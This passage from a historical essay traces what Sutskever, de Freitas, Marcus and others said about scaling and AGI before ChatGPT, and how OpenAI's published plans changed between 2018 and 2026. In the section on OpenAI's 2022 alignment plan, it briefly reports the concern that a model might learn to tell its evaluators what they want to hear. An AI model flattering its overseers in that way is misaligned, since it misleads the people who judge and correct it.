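He said the remaining work was to make models bigger, safer, more efficient and faster, with "smarter memory", more kinds of input and "INNOVATIVE DATA". Solving these problems, he wrote, "is what will deliver AGI". He gave S4, a network design for handling very long sequences, as an example of useful research. He saw no need for philosophy about symbols, the abstract units of logic and language that some researchers want to build into AI by hand, because large networks could already create and manipulate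 them. He added that Sutskever and Sutton were both right. He considered Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" sweet, and said he had learned it from the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton a decade before.

De Freitas had said in public, six months before ChatGPT, that the basic approach to AGI was settled and only scaling problems remained. He gave no date, although The Next Web reported him as saying that AGI was apparently within reach in our lifetimes. His claim is hard to test because "smarter memory" and "innovative data" on his list could cover almost any new idea, including changes like the one Legg thought episodic memory would need.

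The Next Web's writer replied that AGI might still be decades or even centuries away. The console comparison was too harsh, though, because Gato's earlier training helped with three of the four new tasks, and storing old games does not help a console learn a new one. The comparison does fit the fourth task, boxing, where the earlier training did not help.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, gave a longer answer in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. He called de Freitas's position "Scaling-Uber-Alles", though he conceded that the name was not entirely fair because de Freitas knew that size alone would not be enough. Marcus made three main objections.

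One of Marcus's objections was that large models still made bizarre errors. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could paint an astronaut on a horse, but it failed when asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube. Marcus wrote that critics had already described such failures to combine simple parts correctly in 1988, and that billions of dollars and far larger networks had not removed them. He thought Sutton's account of the past was almost correct, though it undervalued the knowledge that programmers still put into nearly all software by hand. He was more doubtful about Sutton's prediction for the future. He argued that success on some problems does not guarantee success on the rest, and that to assume otherwise was "sheer inductive folly".

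Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling* replied that for about ten years people had expected each increase in size to be the last that helped, and had been wrong each time. This is also an argument from past success, so it can't refute Marcus's last objection, but it shifts some of the burden of proof to him. If every model improves on the one before, a list of the current model's errors is weak evidence of what the next will get wrong. Gopher's results were better evidence for Marcus, because greater size had made little difference to logic and common sense. Marcus allowed that scaling might yet work, but he later hardened his view, and in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* he declared the idea finished, more than three and a half years after he began his campaign.

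The most informative reply came from Murray Shanahan, a senior scientist at DeepMind, who wrote, "Maybe scaling is enough. Maybe." He saw very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would lead to human-level generalisation, and was glad that the company was "working in multiple directions". He and de Freitas both worked at DeepMind and were discussing the same system, so access to unpublished results did not by itself settle the question there.

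### Did DeepMind's culture get in the way?

*Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, an unsigned essay by a former DeepMind researcher, offers an explanation that has less to do with theories of intelligence. Written after Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine in 2023, the essay takes for granted that DeepMind had the skill and money to build such a model and gives three reasons why OpenAI did so first.

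DeepMind had chosen problems with an agreed measure of success, such as Go and protein folding, but no score could show when a language model such as GPT-3 was finished. Scaling also brought little academic prestige. Reviewers tend to reject work that makes a system bigger and better without a new algorithm as "just engineering", so a laboratory that measures itself by papers in leading journals has little reason to spend heavily on it. According to the essay, comparatively few of GPT-3's authors had traditional elite careers in machine learning. The work was risky too, because nobody knew in 2019 that lowering the loss on internet text would produce GPT-3's abilities. OpenAI had more reason to take that risk because many people thought it lacked focus, while DeepMind had already succeeded with AlphaGo.

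A passage from Mallaby's book, quoted in the LessWrong post *Book review*, supports the point about prestige. It says that Sutskever loved OpenAI's reverence for engineers, while Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". Arthur Mensch, who worked on Chinchilla and then co-founded the French company Mistral, told Sifted that he left because DeepMind was "not innovative enough". He had a competing company to promote, and he may have been describing DeepMind after ChatGPT more than in the years before GPT-3.

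The point about targets is less convincing. Language models did have a score, the loss, and by January 2020 OpenAI had shown how regularly it fell as models grew. But people still lacked a reason to care about the score, so the explanation again depends on what they believed. DeepMind's culture also did not stop it from building Gopher once GPT-3 had shown that the approach worked. Culture probably explains why DeepMind was slow to take the risk, and Hassabis's doubts explain why the person in charge thought it a poor one. The two are hard to separate because he had shaped the culture. A record of DeepMind's managers turning down a proposal for a very large language model in 2018 or 2019, with their reasons, would help show which mattered more.

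Hassabis's move from chief executive to chairman in August 2026 does not help settle the question. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, and a Google spokesperson said Hassabis would concentrate on science and long-term strategy. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, linked the change to a difficult year in which Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro repeatedly missed its release dates. DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritize AI coding, which one of them traced to the summer of 2025.

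## What did Ilya Sutskever say in public before ChatGPT?

In May 2022 Nando de Freitas announced that AGI was now a matter of scale, and added that Ilya Sutskever was right. By then Sutskever had been making parts of the same case in public for nearly seven years. In February 2018 he said that larger language models would go "surprisingly far". In November of that year he told an AI conference to take near-term AGI seriously. But he did not give a date for AGI in any of the statements below, and he described its dangers without saying how likely he thought they were.

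### Perception first

Sutskever's earliest claims were about tasks such as recognising objects and speech. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions* describes free public talks that he and Jeff Dean gave when both worked at Google. They were confident that, given enough training data, a large network with ten layers could match people at any perception task that takes them a tenth of a second. A neuron fires about ten times in that time, so the brain can perform only about ten steps, and each layer of a network performs one step.

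*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, 2014), presented at a conference in Montreal, applied the approach to translation. One deep network turned an English sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a second network generated a French sentence from that list.

In August 2015, Sutskever told Beyer (2015), in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, that anyone who trains a very large and deep network on a lot of data "will almost necessarily succeed". He said this holds only if some setting of the network's parameters solves the problem, since otherwise no learning algorithm can find a solution.

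Success here meant low error on a task for which people had labelled the right answers. He told Beyer that learning without labels was "mysterious". He could not say what he wanted from it, and it had not yet made a profound difference to any important application. Language models learn without labels, because the text itself supplies each next word. So in 2015 Sutskever was publicly confident of something close to the loss claim, but gave no sign of expecting general ability to come from predicting text.

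### AGI as "a serious possibility"

In *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, Sutskever (2018) told students at MIT much more about what he expected. He gave the lecture on 1 February, four months before OpenAI published GPT-1, and the recording went online on 25 April.

Most of the lecture was about games and robots. In what he called a speculative digression, Sutskever suggested that a society of competing programs might develop language, trade and politics, and that fully general intelligence might emerge there. OpenAI's Dota program had gone from random play to beating the world champion at the one-on-one game in about five months. If he was right about such a society and its programs improved at that speed, he said, their competence would rise very rapidly.

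He was firmer about the eventual outcome, and thought it more likely than not that the systems OpenAI trained would one day be "dramatically smarter than us". He said people would then face the technical problem of getting such systems to pursue the goals they chose, and the political problem of agreeing on those goals. For the technical problem, he showed a simulated leg that had learned to do a backflip after people chose the better of two attempts about 500 times.

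Language came up only when an audience member called the state of language generation "pretty abysmal". Sutskever agreed that it was far from great, but said that making existing models larger and deeper would go surprisingly far without any particular innovation. He thought that a model with a thousand layers would be "pretty amazing", and that researchers would soon have the computing power for one. He also said that something fundamental was missing, because a model stops learning when its training ends. *Ilya Sutskever*, a later set of notes on the lecture, calls the answer a famous prediction. The answer does express the ability claim, a year before GPT-2, but a student could easily have concluded from the lecture that OpenAI's plan for AGI was self-play.

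On 9 November 2018 Sutskever gave a keynote at the AI Frontiers Conference. He said that OpenAI had reviewed six years of progress and concluded that near-term AGI was "a serious possibility", according to Synced's *OpenAI Founder* (2018). His evidence included:

- the error rate in a standard image-recognition test, which fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.1 per cent in 2016
- a standard score for English-to-French translation, which rose from 37 in 2014 to 45 in 2018
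- programs that beat professional players at Go and Dota 2
- the 300,000-fold growth in training compute that OpenAI had described in May

Sutskever urged the audience to prepare for badly specified goals, malicious use and economic growth that did not improve people's lives. He was claiming that AGI was near and dangerous, sixteen months after making a bolder version of the claim in an email to Elon Musk. His evidence showed fast progress on particular tasks, and he did not guarantee that this progress would lead to AGI. Synced contrasted his claim with the view of Gary Marcus, who thought deep learning was "one tool among many" and unlikely to produce AGI on its own.

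Five months later, in April 2019, Sutskever sounded much less urgent. He said on Voices in AI's *A Conversation with Ilya Sutskever* that nobody knew how long AGI would take and that "important missing pieces" remained. He placed computers smarter than people "in the far future, many years or decades away". But he argued at length that AGI was possible. His reasons were that the brain is made of matter, so a large enough computer could in principle simulate it, and that one learning algorithm already worked for vision, speech, games and language.

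The two statements are compatible, because someone can think AGI is probably decades away and still take the possibility of an early arrival seriously. But they would have left listeners with very different impressions. At the conference he was urging AI specialists to prepare, whereas on the podcast he was answering a host who asked, on behalf of a general audience, whether AGI could be built at all.

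### Why predicting a word might require understanding

Sutskever's main argument for language models was that a system can't predict text really well without understanding it. He had opened the MIT lecture with the theory behind this, applied to data in general. If researchers could find the shortest program that reproduces a set of data, they could use it to make the best possible predictions, because the program must use every regularity in the data to be that short. For example, a million digits of pi look random, but a few lines of code can produce them all, and anyone who finds those lines can predict the next digit.

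A text comes from a person who knows certain things and wants to say something about them, so on this argument the best predictor of the text would include some model of that person and of the subject. Nobody can search through all possible programs, but Sutskever regarded training a deep network as a workable substitute. Shane Legg's reason for taking predictors seriously came from the same branch of mathematics.

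In October 2019, Sutskever told readers of The New Yorker, in *The Next Word* (Seabrook, 2019), that if a system predicts the next word well enough, "then it ought to understand" (quoted in Mind Matters, *Can a Machine Really Write for the New Yorker?*, 2020). He also predicted of GPT-2 that with enough compute and data "it will do amazing things". *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, a sceptical essay in The Gradient, opens with that prediction.

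In October 2021, Sutskever used a detective story to explain how predicting the next word can show understanding. He was talking with Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI. Near the end of the book, the next word is the name of the criminal. A reader who has followed the clues can narrow it down to one or two people. Sutskever said that a network that can do the same must have understood something important about the plot. Scale AI's *What's Next for AI Systems & Language Models* (2021) has the full exchange.

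Suppose the novel in this example has five suspects. A model that can predict only that a name comes next gives each suspect a probability of 20 per cent, for a loss of 1.61 on that word. A model that gives the culprit 90 per cent has a loss of 0.11, so training does reward solving the case. But if the novel has 100,000 tokens, this improvement lowers the average loss by only 0.000015. A model can therefore predict almost the whole book well without being able to identify the culprit.

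The main objection is that a model may predict well by using shortcuts. Crime writers like to make the least obvious person guilty, so a model could beat chance by learning that habit. It might also have read a review that gives away the ending. After reading Seabrook's article, the linguist Mark Liberman tried GPT-2 for Language Log's *Danger*. He suspected that its output would routinely contain "world modelling failures" (quoted in New Savanna's *GPT-2 sure demos impressively*, 2019), and he warned against judging a system by demonstrations.

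Sutskever could have accepted everything Liberman found, because he had claimed only that a system which predicts well *enough* will understand. That claim is hard to test because nobody can say how well is enough, so a believer can blame any failure on prediction that is not yet good enough. Sutskever admitted part of the difficulty in 2022, when he called understanding "a bit of a nebulous concept". He added that researchers can at least measure how well a network predicts, and work on improving that.

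The argument therefore depends on evidence that prediction has produced some understanding. Sutskever gave Wang an early example. Before transformers existed, OpenAI had trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. One of its neurons came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, which helps predict what the reviewer will write next. GPT-3's arithmetic was stronger evidence of the same kind. Both cases support the view that predicting text can teach a network particular skills, but they don't show that it will teach every skill people have.

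### How far would scaling go?

Sutskever told Wang that scaling might reach a limit at some point, but that people had announced the limit every year for ten years and "it would be unwise to bet against deep learning". He had few worries about the next few years, but after that he expected a shortage of data in specialised fields. A model trained on the internet might converse well about most subjects but fall short as a lawyer, because it would have seen much less legal text. He also thought that a network trained only on text might miss something that people learn by seeing and walking around, which was one reason OpenAI had begun to combine text with images.

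He discussed these limits more fully on Spencer Greenberg's podcast, Clearer Thinking. The episode is dated 27 October 2022, five weeks before ChatGPT's release, although its title now includes the phrase "ChatGPT Co-Creator". Sutskever mentions a recent joint statement by OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, published that June, so he probably recorded the interview in the summer or early autumn.

In Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), Sutskever called it "undeniable that we will go extremely far" with the current approach. But he thought that only making GPT-3 larger would leave gaps. He said the larger model probably wouldn't beat the world chess champion unless someone had put a lot of excellent chess on the internet. He also said that GPT-3 knew something about nearly every topic, while a person knows a few topics much more deeply and is very selective about what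 to read.

Greenberg raised two standard objections with Sutskever. The first was that neural networks can't reason with symbols. Sutskever replied that the brain is a neural network and can do so, and that GPT-3 did much better at mathematics when asked to write out its steps. The second was that intelligence needs a body, which was much the same reason Demis Hassabis had doubted language models. Sutskever allowed that a body might make things a lot easier, but said the internet's vast amount of data could probably make up for not having one.

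He also explained why so few researchers had expected GPT-3. He said that people who work closely with a system are so aware of its failures that they underestimate what a larger one will do. Academic researchers also tended to compare methods on fixed datasets, where a larger network did little better than a small one, so size looked unimportant. He called belief in large networks "a major, major part" of the advance. When Greenberg asked why OpenAI had believed when others hadn't, Sutskever said this was much harder to answer.

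### The "slightly conscious" post

On 9 February 2022 Sutskever wrote on Twitter, "it may be that today's large neural networks are slightly conscious." Futurism reported the post the same day and noted that he might have been joking. He did not say which networks he had in mind, what he meant by "conscious" or why he thought so. He had raised a related idea in 2019, when he said on Voices in AI that people might one day build a machine that was "fully aware".

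People argued more about the post than about anything he had said about AGI, although it expressed none of the three beliefs about scaling. Being conscious usually means having experiences, such as pain, which an animal can feel without being able to do most human work. A machine could outperform people at most of that work without having any experiences.

Some researchers disputed the claim itself. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, answered "Nope", not even for small values of "slightly conscious". He thought consciousness needed a particular large-scale design that no current network had. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on cause and effect, wrote that a system must first show "deep understanding" of some subject, by which he meant answering questions at three levels: what tends to go together, what would happen if somebody intervened, and what would have happened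 if things had been different. Analytics India Magazine's *Is AI conscious already?* reproduces both replies.

Pearl's test is more relevant to the next-word argument than to consciousness. A mouse presumably feels pain even though it can't reason about what might have been, but a system that can't reason that way has hardly understood a detective story. LeCun's reply depends on a theory of what consciousness requires, and scientists have not agreed on one. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene referred Sutskever to a 2017 paper in which Dehaene and his co-authors argued that the word "consciousness" covers two kinds of information processing. If they are right, nobody could judge Sutskever's post without knowing which kind he meant.

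Others objected to Sutskever making the claim at all. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, complained that after every such remark "it takes months of effort" to bring the conversation back to realistic opportunities and threats. According to Al-Sibai's *Researchers Furious Over Claim That AI Is Already Conscious*, the technology critic Jürgen Geuter suggested that it was "just a sales pitch" for a start-up. Last Week in AI's *Neural nets are not "slightly conscious"* made the objection most carefully. Its editors thought the claim might be reasonable under a stated definition, and they saw Sutskever's posts more as "scattered thoughts" than as serious announcements. But media outlets had turned this post into headlines about conscious AI. The editors argued that researchers, especially those with large media followings, have a responsibility to inform the public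 accurately, or at least not to mislead it.

Walsh's complaint is about how such remarks affect public debate, so it would apply even if the post were true. Geuter's doubt about the motive doesn't settle whether the claim is true. OpenAI did sell access to its models, but it is not obvious that customers would pay more for a model that might be conscious.

Sutskever also had some support. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who was then running Tesla's AI work, replied only "agree", according to *The Black Box Awakens* (2022). Sam Altman defended his colleague but said he did not think that GPT-3 or GPT-4 would be conscious "in any way we use the word". Tamay Besiroglu, an MIT researcher, was disappointed to see so many prominent people "ridiculing this idea" and became less hopeful that the field could deal with the strange and important questions ahead. Futurism presented this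 as a defence of Sutskever, but Besiroglu was mainly defending the question as worth discussing, and he added that he was not sure any of these models were conscious.

In his next post in the dispute, Sutskever wrote "Ego is (mostly) the enemy" but did not explain what he had meant. The dispute probably made him better known outside the field, but newspaper readers would have learned almost nothing from it about why he expected larger models to keep improving.

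### What had he said about danger?

Sutskever's darkest public statements before ChatGPT were in Tonje Hessen Schei's documentary *iHuman* (British Council, 2019). He said that AI would solve all of today's problems but could also "create infinitely stable dictatorships". Business Doc Europe reported his warning that people had to program the first AGIs correctly the first time.

Sutskever is starker in a short film released in November 2023. He says that people don't hate animals but don't ask their permission before building a highway, and he expects AGIs to treat people in roughly the same way. The film repeats some of his lines from *iHuman*, so this passage may be just as old. But the film also contains material about ChatGPT, so it isn't proof of what audiences had heard from him in 2019.

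He was milder when he talked to Wang in 2021. He said he had once thought of AI as an "endless good" and now expected problems from misuse and from its "peculiar properties". He noted that GPT-3 often didn't do what people asked even when it could, and said that getting systems to follow people's intentions would matter more as those systems became more powerful. But he expected one part of the problem to get easier, because larger models responded better to instructions about how to behave.

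He spoke more seriously to Greenberg in 2022. He said that AI could have an effect in "an epic negative direction" and that a badly designed system could produce outcomes nobody intended. He called superintelligence "one hell of a thing" and said that such systems might be very tricky to handle, though unexpected discoveries might make things work out. Greenberg then raised the view that nobody should build them before knowing how to make them safe. Sutskever said he would comment on the question "rather than answer it", and concluded that it was impossible not to build AI and that people had to do it as carefully as possible.

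| Date | Where he spoke | Belief expressed | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Interview with Beyer | Close to the loss claim, for labelled tasks | Almost certain |
| February 2018 | MIT lecture | Ability claim for language; AGI eventually | Confident of both, with no date |
| November 2018 | AI Frontiers keynote | AGI claim, both near and dangerous | "A serious possibility" |
| April 2019 | Voices in AI | AGI eventually | Confident that it would come, unsure when |
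| October 2019 | The New Yorker | Ability claim | Confident, if prediction became good enough |
| 2019 | *iHuman* | Danger of AGI | Firm about its power, with no odds of disaster |
| October 2021 | Conversation with Wang | Loss and ability claims | Confident for the next few years |
| October 2022 | Clearer Thinking | Ability claim; danger of superintelligence | Very confident of the first; the second was possible |

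By October 2022, anyone who closely followed Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, could have known that he expected language models to keep improving with size, and why, and that he considered AGI possible in the near term and potentially dangerous. They would have had to piece this together from a student lecture, a trade report and several long interviews, in some of which he made AGI sound remote. He did not say in any of them that superintelligence might arrive within the decade or that it could lead to human extinction. He put his name to both warnings in July 2023, seven months after ChatGPT came out.

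## What did OpenAI's published plans say about AGI between 2018 and 2023?

OpenAI published its aims on its website, so people could learn them without hearing Sutskever speak. In April 2018 the company said it was trying to build AGI, feared a race in the last stage of development and expected to publish less. In March 2019 it added that it would need billions of dollars, largely for compute. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI's published plans included no date for AGI and no description of the danger as existential (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). In the first half of 2023 the company called the danger existential and wrote that AI might outdo experts in most fields within ten years.

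### Two clauses of the Charter

OpenAI published its Charter two months after Elon Musk left the board. The company planned to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. Its only statement about timing was that "the timeline to AGI remains uncertain". It expected to need substantial resources, but named no method and did not mention compute. It warned of harmful uses of AGI, too much power in too few hands, and a race to develop it.

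OpenAI was public about its goal of building AGI. On 10 April 2018, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* reported that OpenAI was "all-in on AGI" and wanted machines smarter than people. Eight days later, Jack Clark described the mission to Congress, adding in his written testimony (Clark, 2018) that much of OpenAI's research at the time concerned specific areas, such as the game Dota 2.

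In the Charter's most unusual clause, OpenAI committed to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI worried that developers competing in the late stages of AGI development would have no time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

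Under this clause, OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and would probably succeed within two years. Nobody knew how to calculate that probability, and a company in close competition has reasons to underestimate it. The Charter also did not oblige OpenAI to slow down if it came close to AGI first. But people who thought AGI was a century away would be unlikely to have written a two-year trigger, so the clause is some evidence that OpenAI's leaders thought they might one day have to use it.

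In the other clause, on secrecy, OpenAI said it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce publication of its AI research, most of which it was then publishing, and to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. Sutskever had made a similar point privately to Musk in January 2016, about two years before the public heard it. Ten months after the Charter, OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2.

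The Charter gave only safety and security as reasons for publishing less. Once OpenAI had investors, it also had a commercial reason to keep its methods from rivals, so outsiders could not easily tell why it withheld something.

### Raising money for compute in 2019

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the non-profit's board. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, which for the first investors was 100 times what they put in. Anything above the limit would go to the non-profit.

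In the announcement, Greg Brockman and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI had learned first-hand that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, in addition to new algorithms. It had therefore decided "to scale much faster than we'd planned". Sutskever had made the same case privately to Musk twenty months earlier, but the announcement omitted his estimates of when AGI might come and what the hardware would cost.

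They named much the same dangers as Sutskever had at the AI Frontiers Conference four months earlier: badly specified goals, misuse, and runaway economic growth that did not improve people's lives. They also repeated the Charter's promise about a race and added that OpenAI would merge with a suitable organisation even if OpenAI's investors received nothing.

OpenAI (2019) announced in July that Microsoft was investing $1 billion and that the two companies would develop a computing platform that "will scale to AGI". Brockman listed one advance for each year since 2012, from image recognition to writing text, and attributed them all to neural networks combined with growing computing power. This came close to the scaling hypothesis, though he conceded that each task still required a lot of manual work from engineers.

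Brockman described AGI as a system that could master more fields than any one person, "like a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". This standard differs from the Charter's because a machine could meet it and still be unable to do most paid work, such as nursing or plumbing. He gave no date, described no specific danger and did not mention publishing.

In its own press release, Microsoft (2019) repeated the aim of delivering AGI. Its executives had privately doubted that OpenAI was near AGI, so the wording is weak evidence that Microsoft expected AGI.

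### A forecast in 2021 and a safety plan in 2022

Sam Altman was the first to attach dates to what AI would do, in "Moore's Law for Everything", an essay he published on his own website in March 2021. Altman (2021) predicted that within five years "computer programs that can think" would read legal documents and give medical advice. Within ten years they would work on assembly lines and perhaps become companions, and in the decades after that they would do almost everything, including making scientific discoveries. The forecast about legal documents and medical advice came true on time, leaving aside whether chatbots think.

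The essay never uses the term AGI. The danger Altman described was inequality, because he expected the price of many kinds of labour to fall towards zero and power to shift from workers to owners. He therefore proposed an American Equity Fund that would tax large companies and private land at 2.5 per cent of their value each year and pay the proceeds to every adult citizen.

Altman based his estimate of the payment on the value of American companies, about $50 trillion, and private land, about $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in a decade and then lose 15 per cent of their value because of the tax, which leaves $136 trillion. A tax of 2.5 per cent on that raises $3.4 trillion, or about $13,500 for each of 250 million adults. He based the growth in company values on the average of the past century, so the figure hardly depends on AI. Despite the essay's dramatic introduction,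 a reader could take it for an ordinary tax proposal.

Sutskever, Clark and Daniela Amodei read drafts. Altman also mentioned that smart machines would speed up the revolution by helping people make smarter machines, but he did not present this as a danger.

OpenAI's last plan before ChatGPT, *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), was about getting AI systems to do what people intend, which is known as alignment. In it, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that unaligned AGI "could pose substantial risks to humanity", but they gave no date for AGI. They acknowledged that OpenAI's main method, training with human feedback, would probably not be enough, because people can't reliably judge work that is too hard for them. A model might also learn to tell its evaluators what they want to hear.

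They proposed to proceed in three steps:

1. People would train models by judging their outputs, as OpenAI already did.
2. Models would help people judge harder work. In one test, a model that criticised its own summaries had increased the number of flaws people found by 50 per cent.
3. Models would do most of the alignment research themselves, and people would review it. This relies on research being easier to check than to produce.

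The three men admitted that the least capable model able to help with such research might already be too dangerous. They also thought that future versions of OpenAI's language models could become the research assistants. So fourteen weeks before ChatGPT, OpenAI had said publicly that it hoped to hand part of its own research to GPT-3's successors. It also said it would share its alignment research openly "when it's safe to do so". This was narrower than the Charter, which described a company that published most of its AI research.

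### What appeared only after ChatGPT

In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, Altman published OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that some people in the field considered the risks of AGI fictitious, but that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential". He warned that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could do grievous harm, as could a dictatorship that got such a system before anyone else. In 2021 he had welcomed AI that accelerated its own progress, but he now gave it as a reason to slow down at critical moments.

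He was as vague about timing as the Charter had been, writing that AGI could come "soon or far in the future". He thought it would be safest for AGI to come soon but then improve slowly. If it came later, a large stock of computing power might already exist, and the jump in ability could be more sudden. He also wanted OpenAI to keep releasing more capable systems so that people could adjust gradually.

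Altman said more about OpenAI's past in the footnotes to *Planning for AGI and beyond* (Altman, 2023), which are reproduced in a copy on the Alignment Forum. He wrote that OpenAI had not expected scaling to be as important as it turned out to be, and had changed its structure when it realised this. He added that almost nobody had predicted so much progress from language models, and that AGI now seemed less likely to emerge from programs competing with one another, the route Sutskever had favoured in 2017. He also wrote that OpenAI had been "wrong in our original thinking about openness". It had once thought it should release everything, and now wanted to share access to its systems safely.

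In *Governance of superintelligence*, published by OpenAI on 22 May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever called it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They proposed an international authority, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, with power to audit the largest projects. They also suggested that governments or companies could limit how fast AI capability grew each year. Six weeks later, OpenAI wrote in its announcement of Superalignment that superintelligence could arrive "this decade".

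OpenAI released GPT-4 between the February and May documents, but its leaders must already have known the model well in February. The change from "soon or far" to ten years may therefore reflect what they were willing to say more than anything they had just learned.

| Document | When AGI might come | How to build it | What could go wrong | What OpenAI would publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, April 2018 | "Uncertain" | With substantial resources | Misuse, concentrated power, a race | Most research at first, less later |
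| Capped-profit announcement, March 2019 | No date | Billions of dollars for compute and staff, plus new algorithms | Wrong goals, misuse, runaway economy | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft announcement, July 2019 | No date | Neural networks on a much larger computing platform | No specific danger | Not mentioned |
| "Moore's Law for Everything", March 2021 | Dates for particular abilities only | Machines help to make better machines | Inequality | Not mentioned |
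| Alignment plan, August 2022 | No date | No recipe for AGI; language models would help to align it | "Substantial risks to humanity" | Alignment research, when safe |
| AGI plan, February 2023 | "Soon or far in the future" | Increasingly capable models, released gradually | Existential risk, dictatorship, a race | Access to systems, some open-source work |
| Governance proposal, May 2023 | Beyond expert level in most fields, conceivably within ten years | Under international inspection | Existential risk | Not mentioned |

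In 2018, OpenAI published its goal of AGI, its fear of a race and its expectation of more secrecy. Brockman and Sutskever warned about machines with the wrong goals in 2019. The ten-year estimate, the word "existential" and the proposals for outside control over training were new in 2023.

### What did the staff expect?

A magazine article from this period, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020), reported that OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive. Their estimates differed widely, but half of the laboratory thought AGI was likely within 15 years, or by about 2035. Hao added that people mostly saw the vote as a fun way to bond, so it was hardly a careful forecast. The results may also have been skewed because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to want a job at OpenAI.

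The disagreement among staff suggests that OpenAI was honest when it called the timeline uncertain. But readers would have learned much more from the result of the vote, which OpenAI did not include in any of its plans. The public learned the result in February 2020 from Hao's article in MIT Technology Review.

Judging by the vote, a typical employee in 2020 would have expected a long time to pass before the Charter's two-year trigger required OpenAI to keep its promise. This assumes that the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year, in which case an even chance within 15 years means about 4.5 per cent a year, or 9 per cent within two years. The trigger required a chance of more than 50 per cent that one particular rival would build AGI within two years.

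Hao found a gap between what OpenAI said in public and how it behaved in private. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general)*, quotes her account of three days at the office and nearly three dozen interviews, many of them anonymous. She concluded that competition and the need for money had eroded OpenAI's ideals of openness and collaboration. This is evidence against OpenAI's claims about its own conduct, but it doesn't show that the leaders had privately settled on a date for AGI.

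### Were these texts written for investors and recruits?

OpenAI had financial and recruiting reasons to talk about AGI, whether or not its leaders expected it. Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI was competing with laboratories that did not have to pay market rates for computing because their parent companies owned cloud businesses, and that Musk had reduced his support. The capped-profit announcement ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. Leike, Schulman and Wu also used their list of limitations to recruit, admitting that OpenAI was underinvesting in two areas of safety research and asking specialists in them to apply.

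OpenAI had little to offer investors except the promise of AGI. Brian Merchant argues in an essay for the AI Now Institute that the company had no business model before its popular products and that its leaders expected AGI to supply the profits. Altman once told an audience much the same thing, and when they laughed, he replied that he actually believed it. The capped-profit announcement is consistent with this, since Brockman and Sutskever hoped to work out how to make a return only after creating safe AGI. *OpenAI Under Fire* reports that critics saw the 100-fold limit on returns as a ploy to raise investors' expectations.

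The Microsoft announcement, which accompanied the biggest investment, is the most optimistic of the seven texts about AGI and the only one that doesn't describe a specific danger. This is what one would expect if OpenAI had adjusted its message to suit investors. But a company that cared only about money would also have been tempted to promise AGI by a certain year, and neither announcement does. OpenAI also warned investors in March 2019 that a merger might leave them with nothing.

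OpenAI needed billions because its leaders thought that progress depended on compute, as their emails from 2017 confirm. Its need to raise money is therefore little reason to doubt that the documents show a real belief in scaling. There is more reason to doubt what its leaders wrote about AGI, because exaggeration would have helped them raise money and nobody could check their claims.

### Which promises cost anything?

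With its March 2019 announcement, OpenAI gave up its standing as a pure non-profit and drew immediate criticism. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Human-Centered Open AI Gives Up Nonprofit Status* (2019) mocked its claim to good intentions. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, recalled that he had written his post the day after the announcement but hardly shared it because "lots of people were yelling". OpenAI also said that it would concentrate on new technology instead of commercial products, which meant forgoing revenue. It did so for fifteen months, until it began selling access to its models in June 2020.

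The limit on profits would reduce investors' returns only if OpenAI became enormously successful. It did, and the company removed the limit on 28 October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. *OpenAI completed restructuring* reports that investors can now earn unlimited returns, while a non-profit foundation still oversees the business.

The promise to assist a rival required nothing of OpenAI until a rival met the conditions, and OpenAI has since dropped it from its principles. Altman published a new set on 26 April 2026 that mentions AGI twice, compared with twelve times in the Charter, according to Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026). *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, a news report on Index.vn, also notes that the promise is missing.

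OpenAI's formal mission statement no longer contains the word "safely", as Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, and critics see this as another sign of retreat. It is weaker evidence than it appears, because the 2024 version, quoted by Willison (2026) in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, is almost word for word the mission sentence of the 2018 Charter, which never included "safely". The Charter did promise elsewhere to make AGI safe.

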